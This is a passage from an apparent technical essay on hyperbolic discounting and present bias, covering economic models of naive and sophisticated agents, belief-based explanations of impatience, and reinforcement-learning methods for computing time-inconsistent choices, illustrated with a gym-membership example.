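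The naive gym buyer does not fit this formula. At the start, they value exercising at 2, before the price of the membership, and going home at 0. They buy because they value the menu containing both options at 2. Under the formula, a menu is worth as much as its best option only if nothing else on it is more tempting, so a member should then exercise. The naive buyer goes home instead. *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* defines naivete by this kind of mismatch. It calls a person naive if they prefer keeping a menu to committing to what they will actually choose from it, and sophisticated if they are indifferent.

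A reward that assigns an unrestricted number to every menu could also reproduce the naive buyer's behaviour, with 1 for buying a membership while the gym is open and −1 when it is closed. But ten options can form 1,023 menus, and numbers fitted to some of them would not predict behaviour with the others. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula does make such predictions, because it needs only a u and a v for each option. It can do so because v models temptation, which means the bias is still in the model but has moved from the discount function to the utility function.

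Economists disagree about whether the formula has the right structure. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that set betweenness rules out plausible and important kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations might add up, so that a menu with two tempting desserts is worse than a menu with either one alone.

The choice of theory also affects judgements of welfare. In Strotz's account, a person at different times is like different people, and a restriction may help one at the expense of another. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the person's preferences never change, so removing an unwanted temptation is a clear improvement. If their model implies that smokers would benefit from a higher cigarette tax, it also implies that smokers would vote for one. A vote against the tax would count as evidence against the model. Economists who use time-inconsistent models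 usually judge welfare by the person's initial preferences, which may not match how the person votes.

### What changing plans can cost

Buying an unused gym membership wastes only 1, but changing plans can be far more expensive. Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a network of states linked by steps, each with a cost. At each state, a naive agent adds the cost of the next step to β times the cost of the steps after it, then takes the first step of the route that seems cheapest. In one of their networks, an agent with β = 1/2 can travel through a and b, through c and d, or through c and e:

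| Route | Real cost | As seen from the start | As seen from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 | 18 | Not available |
| c, d | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 16 | 12 |
| c, e | 8 + 2 + 16 = 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent goes to c, planning to continue through d, but then changes its mind and goes through e. It ends up taking the route with the highest total cost, which it did not prefer at the start.

Repeated postponement can do much more damage. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort today, the effort required rises by 90 per cent a day, and the person must do it by day 10. With β = 1/2, doing it tomorrow always seems to take 0.95 times as much effort as doing it today. A naive person therefore puts it off every day until day 10, when it takes 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, units. Kleinberg and Oren proved that the ratio between the naive agent's effort and the least possible effort can grow exponentially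 with the size of the network. They also proved that any large network with such a ratio contains a large structure of this type, in which the agent can repeatedly either finish or put off finishing.

Self-knowledge helps with this job. A sophisticated person knows that if they wait today, they will wait again tomorrow and do the job on day 2 for 3.61. Half of that is more than 1, so they do it today. But self-knowledge can hurt when the person is waiting for something good. Suppose a prize grows from 1 to 613 over the same ten days and the person can take it once, on any day. On day 9 they would take 323 rather than wait for 613, which seems worth only 307. On day 8, a sophisticated person foresees this and compares 170 now with half of 323, so they take the 170. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so they take 1 at the start. A naive person keeps expecting to hold out for 613,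 so they wait until day 9 and get 323.

| | Pays for the job | Receives from the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 1 | 613 |
| Naive | 613 | 323 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 1 |

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) proved that this contrast is general. A sophisticated agent never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, but it may collect an exponentially small share of the available reward. A naive agent always collects at least a share β of the best possible reward, but its costs may be exponentially higher than necessary. People who know they are biased but underestimate the bias can incur costs as high as a naive agent's. Such people may be common, since Le Yaouanq found widespread partial naivety in an experiment on choices between menus.

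These results describe the worst cases, and typical present bias is weaker than in the examples. With β = 0.75, the average that Cheung and colleagues estimated for rewards other than money, a naive person would keep postponing a job whose cost rose by 30 per cent a day, but not one whose cost rose by 90 per cent a day. After ten days, the cost would be 14 times the original at the lower rate, compared with 613 times at the higher rate.

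Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima (2024), in *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias*, studied a less extreme task, in which a naive agent builds up progress towards a goal and larger steps take more effort. If the effort rises with the square of the progress made in a step, an agent whose β is above a certain threshold never gives up partway, whatever the goal and the reward. The threshold is between 0.5 and 0.71, depending on the number of steps. Someone with β = 0.75 would therefore either finish such a task or never start it, while people with a much stronger present bias might start and then give up.

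## Impatience that comes from beliefs about the future

Someone who takes 100 dollars today over 120 tomorrow may doubt that tomorrow's payment will arrive. A discount function can describe a preference for earlier rewards, but the same discount weights can also come from a belief about what will happen to the reward. A person with such a belief will wait once they trust the promise, and if their doubts are justified, taking the 100 dollars is not a mistake.

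### A discount factor as a risk of loss

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first. The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they have not come yet. If λ is constant, the berries last until time t with probability e^(−λt). This equals γᵗ with γ = e^(−λ), so a 10 per cent chance of loss each day gives γ = 0.9. A bird that wants the berries just as much next week as today will therefore make the same choices as an impatient bird that faces no risk of losing them.

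An MDP includes this risk in its dynamics, as a probability 1 − γ at each step of moving to a state where nothing more can be gained. A mistaken hazard rate is therefore a false belief about transitions, like those that Reddy and colleagues estimated for people controlling a machine. Suppose someone can have 5 now or a promised 10 in a week, and believes the daily chance of losing the 10 is 10 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. They value the wait at 4.8 and take the 5, although waiting is worth 9.3. Evidence that such promises are usually kept would change their mind, but it would not affect someone who already trusts the promise and simply prefers rewards sooner.

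### An unknown risk

A constant hazard gives only exponential discounting if it is known, but Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that it can give hyperbolic discounting if it is unknown. Suppose a person thinks that a promise is equally likely to be shaky, with a 50 per cent chance of failing each day, or solid, with a 1 per cent chance. The probability that it lasts one day is the average of 0.5 and 0.99, or 0.745, so the first day of delay reduces the reward's expected value by about a quarter. A promise that has lasted seven days is almost certainly solid, because a shaky one would probably have failed by then, so the eighth day reduces the remaining value by only 1.4 per cent.

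Sozou's result uses a continuous range of possible hazards. In the notation of Moore and colleagues, the person's belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging the chance of survival over this belief gives

d(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ, for λ from 0 to infinity

= (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ

= (1/k) / (t + 1/k)

= 1/(1 + kt)

Other beliefs give other discount curves. Schultheis and colleagues use the wider family of Gamma distributions, which gives the curve 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ. If a is above 1, this curve avoids the infinite values that the ordinary hyperbola produces in processes that never end.

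Some evidence suggests that people hold beliefs of this shape. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that participants' estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically as the delay grew, and fell faster among those who discounted delayed rewards more steeply. This steepness was not significantly related to how they valued gambles with stated odds, so general risk aversion does not seem to explain the link. But the correlation does not establish that doubt about receiving the reward caused the impatience.

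### Updating after each step survived

Time also provides evidence about the hazard. If a promise has lasted t days, high values of λ have become less plausible. By Bayes' rule, the person multiplies the original density by e^(−λt), the probability of surviving that long. The result is proportional to e^(−λ(t + 1/k)), which is again an exponential distribution, now with mean

k/(1 + kt)

With k = 1 per day, the person's effective k falls to 1/2 after one day and to 1/31 after thirty. In the earlier choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 120 in 31, the two payments are worth 3.23 and 3.75 dollars at the start. On day 30, the 100 dollars are worth 100 and the 120 dollars are worth 120/(1 + 1/31) = 116.25, so the person waits as planned, unlike a hyperbolic discounter with a fixed k of 1.

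The gym example changes in the same way. After buying the membership, the person has k = 1/2, so the benefit of 30 one step later is worth 20. Exercising is then worth −16 + 20 = +4, so the person exercises. The naive agent, who keeps k at 1, values it at −1. The Bellman equation also works again, as long as the state records how much time has passed. The chance of surviving the first step is 1/2, and −1 + ½ × 4 = 1, which is the plan's value at the start.

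An ordinary reward function can therefore represent this person if the dynamics include the risk of loss and the state includes the time elapsed. Their discounting is hyperbolic when measured at the start, but they behave like a resolute agent.

Halevy (2005) proved a general version of this in *Diminishing Impatience*. If people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, they keep to their plans if and only if they discount delay itself exponentially, whatever they believe about the risk. For such people, a hazard that falls over time increases patience about distant delays without making them change their minds. In one of his examples, a person is more likely to lose touch with a new acquaintance in the first week than in a given week a year later.

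Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. It can refer to a difference between near and distant choices, as in Sozou's result, or to a preference reversal, in which someone changes their mind about a single choice as time passes. Their example of a reversal, from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, is someone who plans in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April, and then puts it off until 15 April, when it will take eight. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts that the person would instead become even more determined to do it early. That argument goes too far, because in the example with two payments, the larger one is worth 16 per cent more than the smaller one both at the start and on day 30. The difference stays the same because the original plan already allowed for what the person would learn by surviving. The person becomes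 more patient about new choices but still ranks the original payments the same way.

Uncertain risk can produce a reversal if the person treats every choice as though the promise had just been made. They then have k = 1 on day 30 as well, and behave like the naive agent. But this is hard to defend as a belief. If the hazard were drawn afresh every day, the chance of lasting t days would be (1/2)ᵗ, which is exponential. Someone who discounts hyperbolically but treats every promise as new expects to learn from the passing of time and then fails to do so.

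### Children and broken promises

In the marshmallow task, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Psychologists have often treated waiting time as a measure of self-control, partly because children who waited longer did better at school and in later life. *Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) tested whether waiting time also depends on how much the child trusts the researcher.

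Twenty-eight children, aged three to five, first did an art project. A researcher offered each child some worn crayons and promised better art supplies to those who waited, then made a similar offer with stickers. The crayon jar and the sticker packet were deliberately hard to open, so every child waited. Both times, the researcher brought half of the children what she had promised and gave the others only an apology. The marshmallow task followed immediately.

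| | Promises kept | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 12 min 2 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Waited the full 15 minutes | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The researchers assigned the children at random, so a difference in self-control is an unlikely explanation. The groups did not differ systematically in smiling, fidgeting or apparent contentment at the start of the wait, which counts against a simple effect of mood. Kidd and colleagues do not conclude that self-control is irrelevant, and five of the children with a reliable researcher still gave in.

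Later experiments found smaller differences in the same direction. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds in the baseline condition. After failed commitments, they waited 535 seconds if the outcome had been bad and 394 seconds if it had been good, so disappointment alone does not seem to explain the shorter waits. *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* found that five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure.

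A risk of loss does not fully explain why a child waits three minutes and then eats the marshmallow. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it still is, provided the second marshmallow has become no less likely and no further away. But nobody had told the children how long the wait would be. Both groups had twice seen the researcher return after two and a half minutes, so a child still alone after five minutes had some reason to think that this time was different.

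### When the delay is unknown

Waiting in vain can be evidence that the reward is still a long way off. Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable study this with a task in which a participant can wait for a larger sum or give up, take a smaller one and start again. *Multiple Facets of Value-Based Decision Making in Major Depressive Disorder* describes a version with sums of 30 cents and 2 cents and a two-second pause between rounds.

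Suppose the 30 cents are equally likely to arrive at any moment within 20 seconds. The average remaining wait is 10 seconds at first, and 5 seconds after 10 have passed without a reward. Someone who always waits earns about 2.5 cents a second, while someone who gives up after 10 seconds earns about 1.7. Now suppose the money arrives after 2 seconds half the time and after 60 seconds otherwise. If it has not come after 2 seconds, another 58 remain. Someone who gives up at that point earns 4 cents a second, while someone who always waits earns 0.9. Starting to wait and then stopping is the best policy here, although it looks like a loss of willpower to an observer who knows only the two sums.

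McGuire and Kable make this argument and test it on people in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers’ willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*. In their *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* (2012), some conditions rewarded persistence and others rewarded giving up early, and participants adjusted how long they waited as they gained experience. The conditions had matched reward rates, which matters because people may also give up sooner when rewards are plentiful. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants were about three times as likely to quit when a few delays were very long as when delays were spread evenly, but reward rates also differed between the two settings.

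*The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* replicated this adjustment in waiting time and found that inducing stress did not affect it. Stressed participants still waited an average of 6.45 seconds longer where persistence was beneficial.

In *Rational temporal predictions can underlie apparent failures to delay gratification*, Kable extends the explanation to abandoned diets and unused gym memberships. The explanation fits someone who trains for two months, sees no improvement and concludes that getting fit will take longer than they thought. It fits the naive agent less well, because that agent goes home without exercising and so learns nothing about how long the benefit takes.

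Dasgupta and Maskin had earlier used uncertain timing to explain preference reversals between two rewards. Their blackbird can watch only one bush, with raspberries that will probably ripen soon or more nourishing blackberries that will probably ripen later. Either crop might ripen early. For example, let the raspberries be worth 10 and due on day 10, and the blackberries worth 15 and due on day 20. The hazard rate is 0.1 per day, and each crop starts with a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before it is due. If neither has ripened yet, the bushes are worth:

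| | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Day 5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Day 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

The bird starts at the blackberries, mainly because they might ripen early, and switches to the raspberries soon after day 5. Each day without ripe fruit makes an early crop less likely, which lowers the expected reward more at the bush with the larger reward. This result depends on assumptions about timing. If only the raspberries could ripen early for a while, days without ripe fruit would make the raspberries less attractive instead.

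The bird gains by switching, so it has nothing to regret. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that regret arises when an urge that evolved for uncertain delays operates when the dates are fixed, as with money saved for Christmas. In that case, their theory resembles the restarted clock, in that people respond to the passing of time as though it were informative when it is not.

### Patient people who cannot see far ahead

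Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who care about the future as much as the present but forecast it badly. To judge an event t days away, such a person imagines it and gets a signal s, which equals its true value u plus random error. The error's variance grows in proportion to the delay, as σ²t. The person also knows that events of this kind have an average value μ and a variance v. The best estimate combines the two:

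estimate = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/v

If μ is zero, the average estimate is u/(1 + αt), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = α. The person gives less weight to distant events because they know less about them.

In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving has a utility of −2 and hitting this pothole has a utility of −4, but most potholes are minor, with a mean utility of −1 and a variance of 1. With an error variance of 9, D is 0.1, so the driver's average estimate is −1 + 0.1 × (−4 + 1) = −1.3. This is better than −2, so the driver carries on and hits the pothole. An observer who knew the pothole's size might infer that the driver cared little about what would happen a few seconds later.

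The model also produces preference reversals. Suppose one outing is worth 100 and another, a day later, is worth 120, with μ = 0, α = 1 per day and a standard deviation of 100 in the value of outings. On the day of the first outing, the person knows its value and on average estimates the second at 60, so they choose the first 79 per cent of the time. If they choose 30 days before the first outing, they prefer the second only 51 per cent of the time, because they can barely estimate the value of either. The model therefore explains impatience on the day better than a firm intention to wait. The intention would be firmer if people misjudged both outings in the same direction, but Gabaix and Laibson's basic model assumes independent errors.

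The model also predicts that a person may agree in advance to something that they will later wish they had refused. Suppose that events of some kind have an average value of 1, that a particular one will have a value of −1, and that α = 0.1. When that event is more than ten days away, the average estimate of its value is positive. A discount function cannot produce this change of sign, because it only shrinks the value of a bad event towards zero.

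Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that impatience varies with how well the decision-maker understands the choice. Monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but very little when the same trade-off looked like foraging. In an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues, people who had an hour to think before dividing work over time chose more patiently. These results are hard to explain with a single fixed taste for the present. They do not show that forecasting errors account for all impatience, and Gabaix and Laibson say their mechanism operates alongside others, including present bias.

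### The same curve without any delay

People can also make mistakes in choices about delayed money because the choices are difficult to work out. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, gave 500 people ordinary questions about delayed payments and "atemporal mirrors", which require the same calculation but involve no waiting. For example, instead of valuing 50 dollars paid in 12 months, a participant might value 50 dollars that shrink by 4 per cent 12 times and are paid immediately. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or 30.64 dollars. Impatience cannot affect it, and any other answer can cost the participant money.

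The answers to the mirrors were still hyperbolic. Participants valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. Impatience fell with delay in the ordinary questions, and it fell 86 per cent as steeply in the mirrors. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirror answers gave β = 0.85, which would normally count as clear evidence of present bias. People who gave low values in one task also tended to give low values in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

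This pattern can arise from the way people answer alone, if their answers change too little with the number of steps. Suppose someone is unsure of the calculation, so they always answer halfway between the correct value and 60 per cent of the original sum. After one step they say 78 per cent instead of 96, which looks like a loss of 22 per cent per step. After 84 steps they say 32 per cent instead of 3, which looks like a loss of 1.4 per cent per step.

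In further experiments, participants rated how certain they were of their answers and answered some questions twice. Among answers that were both confident and consistent, impatience declined with delay only a tenth as strongly as among the rest. Writing the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, under time pressure, made this decline stronger. Many of the questions about delay were hypothetical, but uncertainty had a similar effect when participants chose between real food vouchers.

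In a test resembling the choice between 100 and 120 dollars, Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future and kept the interval between them the same. Implied annual impatience fell by 4.2 percentage points. The equivalent change in the mirrors raised it by 3.8 points, and participants who were less certain showed no larger effect. A real but small present bias therefore seems to remain after one removes the calculation errors that complexity causes. An analyst who fits β to the whole curve will overestimate this bias.

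### Observations that separate belief from taste

The explanations predict the same curve in a single session of questions about dates and sums, so separating them requires changing something else.

| Change | Uncertain risk, with updating | Noisy forecasts | Taste for the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the later reward | Impatience disappears | No effect | No effect |
| Let the person find out what the later reward will be like | No effect | Impatience fades | No effect |
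| Ask again when the earlier reward is due | Keeps to the plan | Often switches | Often switches |
| Offer to remove the earlier option in advance | Not interested | Not interested | Accepts, if sophisticated |

People who expect to know more later should want to keep their options open, so neither belief creates a demand for commitment. But refusing to commit is weak evidence that impatience comes from a belief, because a naive person with a taste for the present would also refuse. Accepting a commitment is more informative. Participants in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment knew how much work they faced and when, yet they postponed it, and many chose to commit to their earlier plan. A model in which people are uncertain about a risk and update their beliefs about it predicts neither the postponement nor the commitment.

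Gabaix and Laibson reply that most such experiments find only a weak desire for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. People can also accept a commitment offer because they are confused about it. But in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, the participants who accepted tended to be those who had put off work. A preference for the present would explain this connection, while confusion would explain it only if it also caused the delays.

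## Computing or approximating a present-biased person's choices

If part of human impatience is a real preference for the present, a program that predicts or advises people has to work out what someone with that preference will do. Working out an agent's choices is routine with exponential discounting, because the Bellman equation lets a program update its estimates one step at a time. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) points out that this works however far away the rewards are. The equation fails for any other discount function, and researchers have replaced it in several ways. Some replacements compute a resolute agent's plan, others compute a sophisticated agent's choices, and one shortcut doesn't match the resolute, sophisticated or naive agent.

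### Using the value as a clock

The smallest change keeps the one-step update but lets the amount of discounting depend on the value itself. William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed this in 2010, and Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, tested it on people. If a single reward of size r lies ahead and is worth V at some moment, then one step earlier it is worth

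V′ = V / (1 + kV/r)

When the reward arrives, V = r, so one step earlier its value is r/(1 + k). Applying the formula again gives r/(1 + 2k), then r/(1 + 3k), which is exactly the hyperbola. The program doesn't need to record time, because it can work out the delay from the value. With k = 1, the value halves over the first step back from the reward, but once it has fallen to r/10, the next step reduces it by only 9 per cent.

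This works only when the agent expects a single reward. With several, r stands for the total reward expected in the trial, and a low value can mean either a distant reward or a small one. A reward of 10 on its own loses half its value over the first step of delay, but only a third if the trial's rewards total 20. Adding a reward therefore makes the others lose less value with delay, and no discount function d(t) describes the resulting agent. For this reason, Schultheis and colleagues object that the method cannot find the best policy for a discount function chosen in advance.

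Zarr and colleagues asked 25 people to choose between an immediate sum and a delayed one, usually paid as three payments of 1,000 dollars. The first payment was 3 to 84 months away and the later ones followed at intervals of one or five years. Over 14 choices, the researchers adjusted the immediate sum until it was worth about as much to the person as the payments. A model that discounts each payment separately and adds up the results generally fitted better than the altered update, even though two of the three researchers had devised that update. The payments were hypothetical and the answers noisy, so this is modest evidence for an ordinary discount function.

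### Averaging many exponential learners

A hyperbola is an average of exponential curves, as Sozou showed in the argument about unknown hazards. If γ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ is 1/(1 + t). For other values of k, one can draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and set γ = uᵏ, since the average of uᵏᵗ is 1/(1 + kt). A program can therefore run many standard learners side by side, each with its own γ, and average their values.

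*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) proposed this as a model of the brain. Its simulated animal contains many "micro-agents" that each discount exponentially and vote on a single action. The animal was tested in a standard experiment in which the delay to one of two rewards is adjusted until the animal chooses both equally often. Its choices traced a hyperbola, and a few dozen micro-agents were enough for a close approximation.

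Each learner must keep its own table of values. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared a ten-step wait in a single state with the same wait split into ten states. When the learners shared one table, the program averaged their discounts at every step and multiplied the averages together, so it discounted the split wait exponentially. Multiplying by the first hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + k), at each step also produces exponential discounting. With k = 1, a reward ten steps away then gets a weight of 1/1,024 instead of the hyperbolic weight of 1/11.

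In this scheme the learners share one course of behaviour, so each learns the value of a state from what the whole agent goes on to do there. A sophisticated agent values actions in the same way. The original simulations had no costs, and the agent chose actions in proportion to their value. In the gym example, which has costs, an agent that used this scheme but always chose the action it valued most would stay away. The average learner prefers to go home after joining, so every learner comes to value membership at 0 and buying it at −1. Zarr and colleagues mention later work in which the agent in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model committed in advance to a larger reward, as a sophisticated agent would.

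William Fedus and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). As Moore and colleagues write the method, it differs in one important respect, because each learner follows the policy that is best for its own γ:

Q(s, a) = the average over γ of Q*(s, a; γ)

Here Q* is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally with discount factor γ. The average is exact if all the learners value the same stream of rewards, but not once they make different plans.

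### Averaging on the gym numbers

The gym example from Skalse and Abate shows how large the error can be. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit of 30 comes a step after that. If γ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the averaged discount weights are exactly those of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, who values buying a membership and then exercising at 1.

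As before, only learners with a γ above 8/15, or 0.53, exercise after joining. The others plan to go home.

| γ | Own plan after joining | Value of buying under own plan | Value of buying if forced to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Go home | −1.00 | −3.13 |
| 0.50 | Go home | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| 0.75 | Exercise | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| 0.90 | Exercise | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| Average over all γ from 0 to 1 | | 1.76 | 1.00 |

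The average under each learner's own plan is

−1 + ∫ (−16γ + 30γ²) dγ, for γ from 8/15 to 1

= 1.76

No plan is worth that much to the person, who can either exercise or go home but not both. The patient learners' values include the benefits of exercising, while the impatient learners' values leave out its costs because their best plan is to go home. More generally, the average of several maximum values is never lower than the maximum of the averages, so the method tends to overrate actions that keep different plans open.

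At the original price, the error does not change the purchase. The averaging agent buys, then values exercising at −1 and goes home, just like the naive agent. But if the price rises to 2.5, the best plan that includes joining is worth −0.5, so the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents would all refuse the membership. The averaging agent still values buying at 0.26, so it buys.

### Adding elapsed time

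A program can avoid this error by working out a single plan and recording how much time has passed. Schultheis and colleagues do this in continuous time. Their equation treats the discount function as a chance of survival with a hazard rate α(t), which can change over time:

α(t) V(x, t) = the largest value, over actions u, of [R(x, u, t) + the rate at which V changes]

The left side is the value the agent expects to lose per unit of time because the process might end. It must equal the reward coming in plus the expected growth in V as time passes and the state x changes. For the generalised hyperbola 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ, the hazard is a/(b + t), which falls over time. A neural network is trained to represent V by reducing the gap between the two sides at randomly chosen states and times. The method requires known dynamics and a finite set of actions.

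In one simulation by Schultheis and colleagues, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it and earn interest. It spends at first and invests later, when the hazard has fallen. They call this a preference reversal, but it is the opposite of the human pattern, because the agent becomes more patient as time passes. The agent is resolute, since it intended this change from the beginning.

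Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, give the equivalent for separate time steps. When each action has one definite result,

Q(s, a, t) = R(s, a) + [d(t + 1)/d(t)] × the largest Q(s′, a′, t + 1)

The ratio of successive weights replaces γ. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), it is 1/2 for the first step and 2/3 for the second. A gym member therefore values exercising at −16 + (2/3) × 30 = 4. Buying is worth −1 + (1/2) × 4 = 1, the correct value, so the agent buys a membership and exercises. These values are the same as for the person who updates a belief about a risk, so a program of this type cannot represent anyone who abandons a plan.

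Moghimi and colleagues fault Fedus and colleagues for using a policy that ignores elapsed time. Such a policy restarts its discounting at every step, so it need not be optimal for any fixed objective. The gym numbers support this. Moghimi and colleagues also follow Schultheis and colleagues in arguing that such a policy cannot produce preference reversals. This is misleading, because restarting the discounting is what makes a naive agent buy a membership and go home, and the averaging agent does the same. However, a stationary policy cannot act differently in the same state merely because more time has passed.

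As a repair, Moghimi and colleagues propose keeping the collection of exponential learners but changing their weights. After t steps, each learner's weight is multiplied by γᵗ and all the weights are rescaled, so impatient learners gradually count for less. One step into the gym example, the weighted average value of exercising is 4 instead of −1. For processes that never end, they also suggest capping the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t). When d(t) = 1/(1 + t), this ratio reaches 10/11 after nine steps and would otherwise keep rising towards 1. With a cap at 10/11, the agent discounts hyperbolically for nine steps and exponentially from then on, which keeps the total value finite.

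The researchers compared their method with a version that ignores elapsed time on 50 Atari video games, using the same hyperbolic discounting for both. Their method scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. They trained three copies per game, for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. Giving the other version a clock without changing its objective did not eliminate the difference. These results matter for building agents that play games well, but they do not show that the method predicts people better, since a person who keeps changing plans would also be expected to do worse than one who keeps to the best plan.

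A program can compute the naive agent's choices without a new equation by rerunning the resolute agent's calculation at every step and carrying out only the first action each time. The drawback is that it must solve the whole problem repeatedly.

### Finding an equilibrium between selves

Each choice a sophisticated agent makes depends on what it will do later. Economists treat this as a game between the person's successive selves and look for an equilibrium, which is a policy that no self wants to depart from if the later selves follow it. If the process has a last step, as in the gym example, one can find the equilibrium by working backwards from that step.

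A process that never ends has no last self to start from. The natural approach, called policy iteration, is to guess what the later selves will do, work out the present self's best response in every state, use that as the next guess and repeat. Each round is guaranteed to give a policy at least as good as the one before if discounting is exponential, but not with other discount functions.

*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) shows how this can fail, using a two-state example that resembles an unpleasant job. Each day in the job gives a reward of −2, quitting adds a further −4 that day, and all later rewards are zero. The discount function is ½ × 0.99ᵗ + ½ × 0.01ᵗ, which is very close to quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99.

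| What the person expects of later selves | Cost of quitting today | Cost of staying today | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| They hardly ever quit | 6 | 2 + about 51 | Quit |
| They quit tomorrow | 6 | 2 + about 3 | Stay |

If the first guess is that the later selves will stay, the best response is to quit. If the later selves will quit, the best response is to stay and leave quitting to tomorrow's self. Policy iteration therefore alternates between the two for ever. It never reaches the equilibrium in between, in which the person quits with a probability of just under one half each day and quitting and waiting seem equally good.

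Cao and Wang add an entropy bonus to the reward, with weight λ. Choices then follow a softmax with α = 1/λ, so a small change in the expected future produces a small change in behaviour. They prove that an equilibrium then exists even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, if rewards and transitions meet certain growth conditions. As λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem, which may involve random choice.

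They also proved that policy iteration converges if discounting is strong enough, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. That factor contains 1/λ, so a smaller λ stays closer to the original problem but requires stronger discounting for the proof to apply. In the job example, where λ is only 0.01 and half of the discount function falls by just 1 per cent a day, the method fails despite the bonus. It converges quickly in a six-state example with faster discounting and λ = 2.5. Models of people who choose day by day may often fail to meet the proof's condition, because most of the estimated impatience applies to the first delay and very little to each later day.

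At the gym, the methods differ as follows:

| Method | Agent it computes | Membership costs 1 | Membership costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion with elapsed time | Resolute | Buys, exercises | Does not buy |
| The same recursion, restarted at every step | Naive | Buys, goes home | Does not buy |
| Learners sharing one course of behaviour, or an equilibrium method | Sophisticated | Does not buy | Does not buy |
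| Average of each learner's optimal Q-values | None of these | Buys, goes home | Buys, goes home |

### A helper that needs to predict someone

All these methods take more work than choosing a single γ, and Moore and colleagues asked whether the extra accuracy is worth it for software that helps people reach their goals. They built on the framework in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). Its main example is a patient who wants a healthy shoulder but finds the exercises unpleasant. An app can offer a badge, which changes the patient's reward, or ask the patient to imagine the future vividly, which makes them discount the future less for a while. Nofshin and colleagues modelled only exponential discounting.

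Moore and colleagues gave the helper one type of intervention, which lowers a hyperbolic discounter's k for a single step. The simulated person moves through a network of states that ends either at a goal worth 1 or at a distractor, such as watching television, which is worth less but may be closer. Each step also takes some effort. The helper receives 1 if the person reaches the goal and −1 if they end at the distractor, and loses a small amount of reward for every intervention (0.1 according to the main text, 0.2 according to the appendix). The helper therefore has to predict when the person would give in to the distractor without help.

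Failing to help someone who needs it is a false negative, and helping someone who would have reached the goal anyway is a false positive. Moore and colleagues looked for a γ that rules out false negatives and keeps false positives as low as possible.

Suppose the distractor is m steps away and the goal is Δ steps further. Ignoring effort, and counting a reward one step away at full value, the person prefers the distractor if its reward is at least

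(1 + k(m − 1)) / (1 + k(m + Δ − 1))

An exponential stand-in prefers the distractor if the distractor's reward is at least γ^Δ. The helper never overlooks a temptation if the stand-in always gives in at least as readily as the person, which requires γ^Δ to be no larger than the fraction above. This condition is strictest when the distractor is one step away and the goal is two, where it becomes γ ≤ 1/(1 + k). Moore and colleagues call this limit γ_safe. It works in every case because a hyperbola is steepest over its first step, and the stand-in discounts every step as heavily as that one. Kurth-Nelson and Redish obtained the same discount factor when they tested a hyperbolic weight applied at every step.

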